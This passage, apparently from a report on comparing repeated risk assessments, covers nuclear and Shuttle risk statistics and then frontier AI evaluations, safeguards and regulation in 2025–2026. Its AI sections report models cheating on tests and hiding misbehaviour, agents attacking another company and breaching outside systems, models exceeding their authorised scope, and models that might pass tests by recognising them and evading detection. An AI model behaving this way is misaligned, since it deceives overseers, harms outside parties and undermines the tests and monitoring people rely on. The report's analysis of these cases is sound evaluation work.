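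The method that takes less computation can miss interactions that cancel each other out. The 2009 draft warns of this in models where raising an input sometimes increases the risk and sometimes lowers it, but it can also happen in an ordinary risk model when some inputs rise and others fall. Suppose an initiating event can lead to an accident through either of two barriers, and one barrier gets worse by exactly as much as the other gets better. Doubling the frequency of the initiating event then has the same effect before and after these changes, so its measured interaction is zero even though it interacts with both barriers.

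None of these methods identifies a single true cause. An owner who wants to know how much the better barrier reduces risk today should use 0.0016 a year, the amount the risk would rise if the barrier were removed. The figure is 0.0008 if the owner wants to know how much the barrier would have reduced risk had the initiating event stayed at its old frequency. The Shapley figure of 0.0012 measures neither effect, but it is useful in a published reconciliation, where the items have to add up and the order would otherwise be arbitrary. The analysts should also print the highest and lowest figure for each large item.

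Averaging makes less sense for the four-cell table of models and systems. The average value of the repair would be about 0.0019 a year, halfway between the estimate from a model that the accident had discredited and the estimate from its replacement.

### Do the intervals disagree?

Even after reconciliation, a lower figure may not be evidence of a lower risk. The NRC compared plants by how much their distributions of core damage frequency overlapped. It was fairly confident that Grand Gulf, in Mississippi, had a lower frequency than Surry or Sequoyah, but it did not consider the difference between Surry and Sequoyah very significant.

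The calculation used for Surry and Peach Bottom gives a more exact answer for the two Shuttle intervals, 1 in 100 to 1 in 45 in 2006 and 1 in 123 to 1 in 59 in 2009. Under the same lognormal assumption, the median is the square root of the product of the two ends. The distance between the ends is 3.29 standard deviations on the logarithmic scale, so

s = ln(upper end / lower end) / 3.29.

The medians are about 1 in 67 and 1 in 85, and s is 0.243 for the earlier model and 0.223 for the later one. If the errors are independent, the gap in standard deviations is

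z = ln(85.2 / 67.1) / √(0.243² + 0.223²) = 0.72,

which gives a 77 percent probability that the later risk is lower. That is only moderate evidence, and Hamlin and colleagues state more firmly that the comparison indicates a decrease.

But the errors are not independent. The two versions give identical figures for several accidents, including a catastrophic failure of the solid-fuel motors, at 6.5 per 10,000 flights. If the true figure were twice that, both totals would be too low by the same amount and the difference between them would be unaffected. The independence assumption wrongly treats this as an error that could affect one total without the other. Allowing for a correlation ρ between the errors, the denominator becomes

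√(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂).

Hamlin and colleagues do not give a value for ρ, but a few trial values show how much it matters.

| Correlation between the errors | Probability that the later risk is lower |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.8 | 95% |

Analysts could get a better estimate by running both versions of the Shuttle through one model thousands of times and counting how often the later version is safer. In each run, both versions would use the same randomly drawn value for each input they share.

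The 77 percent calculation also uses the 2006 figure without adjustment. Replacing that figure with the rough recalculation of 1 in 58 for the unimproved Shuttle, while keeping the 2006 interval width, raises the probability to 88 percent even if the errors are independent.

When two assessments share data, a difference between them is more convincing but agreement is less so, because two teams that use the same failure rate for a pump will agree about the pump even if the rate is wrong. Comparing their totals also will not reveal a hazard that both omit.

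Checking whether two intervals overlap is a poor way to tell whether the risks differ, though many readers do it. If two 90 percent intervals are equally wide on a logarithmic scale and just touch, z is 2.33, and there is a 99 percent probability that the risk with the lower estimate is in fact lower. Intervals that overlap somewhat can therefore be strong evidence of a difference, if the analysts drew them honestly and wide enough.

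Different teams often produce different estimates for the same system, as the Ispra work on system reliability suggested. In the last step of the procedure, an analyst can try to allow for this by adding 2τ² under the square root, one τ² for each team, where τ is the standard deviation of different teams' log estimates for the same system.

For Peach Bottom, z was 1.84 without an allowance for variation between teams, giving a 97 percent probability that the risk was lower in 1990. If 90 percent of competent teams would produce estimates within a factor of five of the typical one, τ is 0.98, z falls to 1.34 and the probability falls to 91 percent. With a factor of ten, the probability is 86 percent.

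The factor of five is a guess, and the published intervals may already include some of the variation between teams. Benchmark exercises are the best evidence for choosing it, but the spreads in the ammonia store benchmark were for single accidents rather than plant totals. The Shuttle comparison needs a smaller allowance because the later model was a revision of the earlier one.

### Accident counts from separate periods

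Two assessments may draw on records from different years. A direct comparison of the counts then avoids the models altogether. Suppose that n₁ events happened in an exposure of T₁ and n₂ in an exposure of T₂. If the rate was the same throughout, each of the n₁ + n₂ events had a chance of

p = T₁ / (T₁ + T₂)

of falling in the earlier period. The number that did so follows a binomial distribution. The unknown rate drops out because the test takes the total number of events as given, and statisticians therefore call it a conditional test.

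For example, a plant loses outside power five times in the ten years before a repair and once in the ten years after it. With equal periods, p is one half. The probability that at least five of the six events would fall in the earlier period by chance is

(6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 7/64 = 11 percent.

The observed rate fell by four fifths, but chance could easily explain the drop. A 90 percent interval for the ratio of the earlier rate to the later one runs from about 0.7 to about 117. If the plant went another ten years without a loss of power, leaving only one in the twenty years after the repair, p would be one third and the probability would be 13/729, or 1.8 percent, which would be fairly strong evidence that the rate had fallen.

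The commercial reactor record does not reach that standard. Two of the three core-melt accidents happened within the first 4,000 of about 15,000 reactor-years. At a constant rate, the probability of at least two of the three happening that early is 18 percent. The Shuttle record is weaker evidence. One of the two losses came in the first 25 of 135 flights, and the probability of at least one coming that early is 34 percent even if the risk never changed. NASA's retrospective model puts the early risk at roughly nine times the final risk, but counting losses could not have revealed this.

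Ending the earlier period at an accident makes the estimated rate too high on average, but this test is still valid. Suppose a system has its first accident and then runs without another for twice as long as it had run before. The test gives a probability of one third, which is exactly the chance, under a constant rate, that the accident-free period after a first accident lasts at least twice as long as the one before it.

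Choosing the dividing date after looking at the record is a bigger problem, because if analysts try many dates and report the one that gives the largest contrast, the reported probability is too low. The test also assumes that each period had a steady rate and that events are independent, so one storm that cuts the power to four plants should not count as four events.

### When the intervals are far apart

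If the intervals do not overlap, the main possible explanations are that the risk changed, at least one team was overconfident, or the teams were answering different questions. Any of these can produce the same pair of intervals, so a reader needs evidence from outside the two assessments, such as operating records, to tell which explanation applies.

*Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) describes a check for this kind of situation. A prior-data conflict occurs when the prior gives most of its weight to values that make the observed data surprising, while other values would explain the data well. Analysts use the prior to calculate the probability of each possible result, then add up the probabilities of all results that are no more likely than the one observed. If the sum is very small, the prior and the data conflict.

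In one of their examples, the prior puts most of its weight on an event having less than a 50 percent chance of happening in each trial. If the event then happens in nine of ten trials, the sum is 0.0001, which indicates a clear conflict. If it happens once, the sum is 0.74.

A risk assessment can serve as the prior. For a gamma prior with shape *a* and exposure *b*, the probability of seeing *n* accidents in *T* years is

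P(n) = [Γ(a + n) / (Γ(a) n!)] × [b / (b + T)]^a × [T / (b + T)]^n,

where Γ extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. This allows both for uncertainty about the rate and for chance in the number of accidents. Simply checking whether the observed rate lies inside the old interval would ignore chance and find too many conflicts.

Suppose a first assessment gives 0.0004 to 0.0018 accidents a year, and a later one gives ten times as much, 0.004 to 0.018. Both are gamma distributions with shape 5, and their exposures are 5,000 and 500 years respectively. The analysts then examine records from many identical systems, covering 1,000 system-years before the intervening event and 1,000 after it.

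If there was one accident in the earlier years and ten in the later years, the check gives 60 percent for the first assessment and 69 percent for the second. Each assessment fits the records of its own period, so the risk probably rose. The count test supports this, because chance alone would put at least ten of the eleven accidents in the later period only 0.6 percent of the time.

If eight accidents occurred in the earlier years and ten in the later ones, the result for the first assessment is 0.02 percent. Its interval was in the wrong place or much too narrow, and the records provide little evidence that the system changed.

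The analysts might also find that the number of accidents depends on how each assessment defines one. For example, each period might have had one accident by the first assessment's definition and ten by the second's, because the second includes fires. Both assessments would then fit the records, and they would disagree because of a difference in scope that an earlier step should have removed.

The records must be ones the analysts did not use to make the assessment. If the second team based its estimate on the ten later accidents, its good fit to them proves very little. A vague estimate can also pass the check easily. Evans and Moshonov show that in a simple yes-or-no experiment, a prior that treats every probability as equally likely can never conflict with the data. A team could likewise avoid conflict by publishing an interval too wide to be useful.

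Evans and Moshonov say that analysts must check the statistical model of the data before they check the prior. The weak and strong priors based on the 1975 reactor prediction show why. With three core-melt accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, the check for conflict gives 9 percent for the weak prior and 5 percent for the strong one, so neither clearly conflicts with the data. If the three Fukushima reactors are counted separately, the number of melts rises to five and the result for the strong prior drops to 0.3 percent. But the formula assumes that melts are independent, and the three at Fukushima were not, so an analyst who blamed the prior for the low figure would be correcting the wrong part of the calculation.

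For most systems, severe accidents are too rare to provide a useful check on the total. Analysts can instead check the inputs, such as how often pumps fail or the plant loses outside power. The rate of small leaks at Surry is a good candidate because the two studies differed on it tenfold. Unlike a conflict in the total, a conflict in an input also helps analysts see which part of the assessments to examine. But checking many inputs will turn up a few conflicts by chance, so one borderline result among fifty is not a concern.

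### What no comparison can recover

If two assessments cover none of the same risks, neither estimate can confirm or contradict the other. For example, if one assessment estimates 0.001 accidents a year from equipment failures and a later one estimates 0.0001 from earthquakes, the difference doesn't show whether the risk changed between the two dates. The models may still share a few inputs, such as the failure rate of a diesel generator. Comparing those inputs could reveal a disagreement about the generator, but not about the total risk.

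Losing the old model is less serious if its total and a description of the old system survive. Analysts can still run the new model on the old system and measure the effect of the physical changes. The difference between the new model's total for the old system and the old published total comes from the change of model. Analysts cannot divide this difference among the old model's inputs, because different combinations of errors could produce the same total.

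If the description of the old system is also lost, analysts cannot identify even the physical changes. In the small system, a fall from 0.001 to 0.0004 could mean that the initiating event doubled in frequency while the barrier became five times better, that the initiating event became 2.5 times rarer while the barrier stayed the same, or that only the analysts' opinion of the barrier changed. The published totals are the same in all three cases. Someone could rebuild the old model from its summary, but they would have to guess the missing inputs, and the reconciliation would partly measure those guesses.

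## Frontier AI models assessed repeatedly in 2025 and 2026

The comparison procedure begins with two figures for the same outcome, but assessments of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, rarely supply them. Most measure what a model can do or describe its risk in words such as "low", without giving the probability of an accident. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm, and find that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often depart from established risk management.

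A new assessment of an AI model usually builds on an earlier one, as METR's assessment of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had judged that small improvements on OpenAI's GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it was studying. In November 2025 it called the new model a "low-risk incremental improvement". It reasoned that the model's measured capability was on trend and that nothing important to those dangers had changed in its design, training incentives or access to other systems. Engineers might reassess a plant in the same way after a minor modification. The method saves work, but an error in the first assessment carries over to the second.

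A capability measurement is more like one input to a PRA than its overall risk estimate. It helps to show how much harm a model could do, but the chance of harm also depends on how the model tends to behave, who uses it and which safeguards surround it. An accident can therefore happen without a change in the capability score, and even a doubling of the score may leave the accident rate unchanged.

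### Measuring a model in hours

The best-known capability measurement is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model is predicted to complete with a given reliability. It does not measure how long the model works, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete.

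METR gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled people have timed many of the tasks, and METR's researchers estimate the length of the rest. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

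At t = h the model succeeds half the time, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that the 95 percent interval for the 50 percent horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. He quotes David Rein, a METR researcher, describing the measurement as "extremely noisy."

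### A correction in March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. The models, tasks and run results had not changed, so the change in method accounts for the whole drop, as the choice of earthquake curves did for the change at Surry.

METR (2026) explains in a post on its modelling assumptions that the mistake was a penalty on steep slopes. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the horizon has to be extrapolated from the curve, and a shallower curve reaches 50 percent success at a longer task length.

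A new model could get a lower time horizon from METR than its predecessor even if the only change was that it stopped failing short tasks. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time, fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures, the fitted curve could be steeper, and it reached 50 percent at a shorter task length.

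METR also tried several other defensible ways of analysing Opus 4.6. The table includes the experiment with the short tasks.

| Change to the analysis | 50 percent horizon |
| --- | --- |
| None (published figure after the correction) | 11 h 59 min |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | roughly 10 h 30 min |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | 9 h |
| Other shapes of curve | about 8 h at the lowest |
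| Adjustment for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

Every alternative lowers the estimate, but the lowest is still within the published interval. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these analysis choices. For the private-tasks row, METR excluded the public tasks because a developer might have trained a model on them. Anthropic said it had not, and the estimate fell almost entirely because the exclusion removed a handful of research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well.

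Equal ratios between horizons can also reflect unequal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises. Someone who compares early progress with later progress could see steady growth even though the later gains were harder to make.

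### Changing the tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The additions narrowed the intervals around its estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the others. By May, it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

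METR extended the tasks again in November, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the new tasks are much longer and some are open-ended. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

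This is a change of scope, because the earlier tasks had clear success criteria that a computer could check, while the new ones also require judgement. A model that scores lower on the new tasks than on the old ones hasn't become less capable. METR would have to run an old model on the new tasks to find out how much of any difference comes from the tasks.

### Eleven hours or more than 270

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results from one set of runs. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

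| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a far larger difference than the March correction made. Under the standard rule, the horizon measures how well the model works within its instructions. If cheating counts as success, it measures how often the model reaches the goal by any means, which may matter more to someone worried that a model will ignore its limits. Discarding the cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval for that estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work.

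The standard rule also makes the result depend on METR's ability to catch cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success. If METR improves its detection, a later model that behaves the same way will get a shorter horizon.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, so it relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This is a reasonable basis for a provisional judgement, but the argument from the trend is partly circular, because one purpose of testing a new model is to find out whether it has departed from the trend.

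### Three runs in ten, then six

Even when the scoring is clear, a small number of runs may not show whether a model has improved. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two saved versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a computer network. The first version finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and a later one in 6 of 10.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference. Like the conditional test for accident counts, it takes the total as given, in this case nine successes in twenty runs. If the two checkpoints are equally good, the probability that exactly k of the nine successes belong to the first is

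P(k) = C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The probabilities for k from 0 to 3 add up to 0.185. Counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this to 0.37.

A doubling of the success rate is therefore compatible with either no improvement or a large one. An analyst who began by treating every success rate as equally likely would put the probability that the later checkpoint is better at 90 percent. The two results differ because the first measures how surprising the data would be if nothing had changed, while the second measures how likely an improvement is, given the data and a fairly generous starting assumption.

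With 30 runs per checkpoint and the same success rates (9 successes and 18), the first probability would fall from 0.37 to about 0.04. With only ten later runs, nine would have had to succeed to give evidence that strong. Even with such evidence, the difference would reflect the model alone only if the institute had kept the test setup the same.

### Two years of progress in one

Developers also assess how much AI speeds up their own research, since faster progress leaves less time to check each new model. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors). By the time it reaches that threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development more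 closely.

Published estimates of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's R&D rose within about six weeks in autumn 2026. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks inside the company. METR estimated 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

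METR attributes the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 to including newer models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). These models added evidence, but they also changed the system being assessed, because they were part of the progress being measured. The choice of comparison affects the estimate more. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across other choices of analysis.

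An estimate of 1.9 is too close to the threshold of 2 to tell whether Anthropic has crossed it. If the uncertainty is lognormal and the median is 1.9, the probability that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 37 percent. If the median is instead the midpoint of the interval on a logarithmic scale, about 2.05, the probability is 56 percent.

The answer also depends on what counts. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. On that basis AI alone accounts for a factor of roughly

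1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7,

which is below the threshold if only the contribution of AI counts and near it if all acceleration does. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that it looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

A similar disagreement had arisen over Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it said a higher true figure seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

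In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both assessments covered the same models at the same date, and METR had seen the private report, so at least part of the disagreement was about how to describe a figure just below the threshold.

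METR's objection to the previous Risk Report, from February, was more basic, because it gave readers reason to doubt the estimate itself. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarsely graded questions.

Outsiders can't fully check the November estimate either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and promised a separate company analysis, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

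OpenAI repeats a simpler measurement. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), it estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents complete on their own rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Better agents probably explain much of this, but the mix of tasks could contribute. The agents succeed at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and at 25 percent of those that involve writing code to run and serve models. If researchers gave them equal numbers of each, the overall rate would be 52 percent. If three quarters of the tasks were monitoring, the same agents would succeed 66 percent of the time. (The mixes are invented.)

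### When incidents happened and when people learned of them

Several incidents in 2026 occurred between assessments, and some became known only months later. An incident has at least three dates: when it happened, when someone discovered it, and when the public learned of it.

| Incident | Happened | Discovered | Disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models breached outside systems during tests | from April | by 30 July | 30 July |
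| Access to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme | June | August | August or later |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 11–13 July | by 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 16 July |

An assessment can include only what its authors know. When METR published its judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, Anthropic's test breaches had begun but were not yet public. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5 in July, after the attack on Hugging Face became public but before it disclosed its own breaches. Detailed evidence took longer to emerge. METR's *Featured Research* dates its investigation of the Hugging Face incident to 26 August, six weeks after the attack.

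The attack also weakens an argument METR made in June. METR had noted that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and that OpenAI had found such incidents by monitoring its internal use of the model. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. In July, however, Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. This was one slow discovery during a test, so it does not show that OpenAI's monitoring of ordinary internal use was poor.

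Delays in discovery make a recent period look safer than it was. Suppose incidents happen at a constant rate and the delay before discovery follows an exponential distribution with a mean of m months. The share of incidents from the last T months that analysts already know about is

1 − (m/T) × (1 − e^(−T/m)).

If the mean delay is two months, about the same as in the Medicare case, analysts know of 83 percent of the past year's incidents but only 37 percent of those from the past two months. A developer that reassesses its models every two months and counts only the incidents since the last assessment would miss nearly two thirds of them. It could correct for this by dividing the count by 0.37, but with only one or two known incidents the result would be very rough.

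Discoveries can also cluster because people start looking. After Challenger, a closer review nearly doubled the Shuttle's list of critical items. OpenAI reports that the work its researchers devoted to safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, and that it grew faster after the Hugging Face incident. More searching tends to uncover older incidents, so a count by date of discovery would rise even if the models behaved no worse. Counting by date of occurrence avoids this error, but counts for the most recent months remain incomplete.

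By the time an incident becomes known, the developer may have replaced the model. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 with a new model card in late November. An analyst who learned in December of an incident from the summer would have to decide how far it applied to the successors. The same question arose for Surry, whose 1990 assessment described the plant as it was in March 1988, but AI developers replace models much faster than nuclear plants change.

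### From "very low" to "low"

In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk (the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions) as "very low". In its September card for Opus 5.5, it rated that model's alignment risk as "low".

Opus 5.5 is a different system, and the public evidence also changed between the two cards, when Anthropic disclosed the test breaches. Anthropic may also have changed its safeguards or its standard for using each word. The labels alone do not show how much any of these changes contributed. For example, if the safeguards had improved, the underlying risk must have risen by more than the ratings suggest.

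Nor do they show how large the rise was. Suppose "very low" means less than 1 chance in 10,000 and "low" means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. A rise from 0.9 to 1.1 in 10,000 then changes the label, while a rise from 1.1 to 90 in 10,000, about eighty times as high, does not. (The boundaries are invented.)

Anthropic could separate the first two causes by rating Opus 5 again using everything it knew in September, as in a retrospective recalculation but with verbal ratings instead of numbers. If Opus 5 were still rated "very low", the new model would be the more likely source of the change. If it were now rated "low", the July rating was too favourable and the two models may be equally risky.

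On 7 August, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and on 1 September it classified the model as Critical. Because the first statement reflected only a lack of evidence, Astra need not have become more capable in between. OpenAI may have finished more tests or preferred to err on the side of caution, and the change of wording does not distinguish these explanations from a real gain in capability.

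OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the classification, which Tenten describes as the first for any of OpenAI's broadly deployed models. The release is consistent with the rating because Critical is a threshold for what a model could do, while the risk after release also depends on safeguards. Better safeguards could reduce the risk from Astra without changing its classification.

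### A new test, run on the old model

OpenAI ran one new test on both GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The test, built after the Hugging Face incident, checks whether a model goes beyond its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI, Sol did so 48 percent of the time and Astra in none of the cases.

Both models were given the same test, so a change of test cannot explain the improvement. A change of safeguards might explain some of it, if Astra ran with them. OpenAI specifies that Sol ran without its production safeguards but does not specify, in the sentence comparing the models, whether Astra did too.

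A score of zero also has an uncertainty interval. If a model exceeds its scope in none of n independent cases, the 95 percent upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. In a hypothetical test of 100 cases, the limit would be about 3 percent. At that rate, an agent that performs thousands of tasks a day could exceed its scope many times daily if its ordinary work resembled the test.

The test also targets a failure that OpenAI already knew about. A model can stop exceeding its scope in one kind of task and still do so in another, just as NASA's improvements after Columbia greatly reduced the risk from foam but did not remove the other dangers to the Shuttle.

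METR had also warned in June, before OpenAI built the test, that it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had already shown considerable awareness of its situation and had reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI presents the fall from 48 percent to zero as evidence that Astra is its most aligned model, which is the more straightforward reading. But a model that recognised the test and behaved well only there would also score zero. METR thinks that assessors cannot distinguish between these explanations through ordinary testing before release, and would need deep access to a developer's internal systems.

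## What repeated pre-release AI assessments should expect and record

The European Union and California have made rules about when a developer must assess an AI model and what it must disclose. Most large developers have also written their own policies.

### When a developer must reassess

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. One way to meet them is to follow a voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety rules appear in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators presume that developers who follow the Code comply with the Act. The duties took effect in August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

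California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares the Code with the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Trigger | EU Code | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model | Full assessment before release, with a report to the EU's AI Office | Public report by the time of release, with a summary of the risk assessments |
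| Change to a released model | New assessment if the change is material, before release if the change is deliberate | New public report if the model is "substantially modified" |
| Time | Updated report every six months for the developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Incident | New assessment if a serious incident or near miss undermines the case for release | Report within 15 days of discovery, but no new assessment |
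| Better tests | New assessment if they undermine the case for release | None |

The Code has the broader triggers. It defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, much like a precursor at a nuclear plant. An incident involving a similar model can also be a trigger, and "similar" is defined broadly enough to include a competitor's model. However, the developer judges whether any of these events has materially undermined its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

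California defines a critical safety incident more narrowly. Most of the kinds it lists require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit such deception. A developer might therefore not have to report an attack on another company's computers that injured nobody. The EU Code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

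Regulators see more than the public does. Developers that follow the Code give the AI Office their full reports but publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. In California, developers publish the release report, which they may redact, but the summaries about internal use are confidential.

Company policies add further triggers, but they keep changing. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed the versions then current at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all dated between April and September of that year. Anthropic has since replaced its version. Two assessments by the same company a year apart may therefore follow different rules. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover several models at once, and issued them in February and August 2026.

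A policy change can look like a change in risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria and found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear explanation. They point out that without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker commitment. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so a model could become acceptable because a rival released something equally dangerous.

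The highest overall score was 34 percent and the median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria largely from a proposal that one of them, Siméon Campos, co-wrote, and they scored what the companies promise in their documents rather than what they do. The low scores are therefore better evidence of vague policies than of careless practice. But vague policies still make two ratings hard to compare, because the rule behind each may be impossible to reconstruct.

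### Five years for a reactor, two months for a model

Long before AI developers, nuclear analysts had to decide how often to update their risk assessments. In *Scheduling Updates of Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, Paula, Guthrie and Campbell (1992) reviewed seven years of changes to the design and procedures of Arkansas Nuclear One-Unit 1, an American reactor. They concluded that owners should update a PRA at least every five years. They called this preliminary because they had studied a single plant and considered only core damage frequency. They did not consider the cost of updating.

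Each change at the plant had a minor or moderate effect on the PRA, but the combined effect was substantial. Paula and colleagues also compared two generations of PRAs made about five years apart and concluded that progress in methods was itself a reason to update them.

Nuclear plants have varied in how they update their risk assessments. *A History and Proposed Development of the Sizewell B Level 2 PSA* (Hudson, 2024) reports that the operator of Sizewell B in England justified using a largely unchanged assessment of severe accidents for about 30 years. The Borssele plant in the Netherlands has had a "living" assessment, which analysts keep up to date, since 1995. *A Plant's Perspective on a Full Scope PSA Update* (Roose, Schoonakker and colleagues, 2014) describes how a review by the International Atomic Energy Agency some 20 years later still led to further changes in the model.

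Anthropic published its system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 about two months apart, so it reassessed roughly thirty times as often as the nuclear study advised. But it also had more to reassess, because each model was new, while the reactor's owner had made mostly small changes to an old plant. At this pace, the EU Code's six-month limit will seldom matter for a developer's leading model, because the developer will usually release a successor first.

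The finding about small changes is more useful to AI developers than the five-year figure. If a developer makes ten changes to a model or its safeguards, and each raises the risk by 8 percent, the risk rises by a factor of 1.08^10, or about 2.2. A developer that reassesses only when a single change adds more than 10 percent would not reassess after any of these changes. California's trigger has this weakness if developers apply it to one change at a time, and the law lets them decide what counts as a substantial modification.

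The EU Code also lets a developer reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. This saves work, but after several rounds of reuse the developer may be relying on a test of a model it no longer offers. To avoid this, the developer could measure each change against the last full assessment instead of the last release.

### What to expect from repeated assessments

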